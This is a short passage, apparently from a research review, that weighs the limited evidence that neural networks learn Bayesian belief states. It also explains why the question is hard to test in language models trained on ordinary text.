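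There is much less evidence that neural networks generally learn posteriors. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and didn't test whether the networks carry out Bayesian updates. Balcells and colleagues studied much larger models, but chose processes that those models could predict well and that had distinctive belief geometry. When Kalburge and Lengyel used another loss, and when Abdullah X compared trained networks with untrained ones, most of the evidence for learned posteriors disappeared.

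Models trained on ordinary text are harder to test because nobody can calculate the correct belief state for such text. Shai and colleagues expect that state to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model could then represent it only in compressed form, and we don't know which distinctions the compression would keep.
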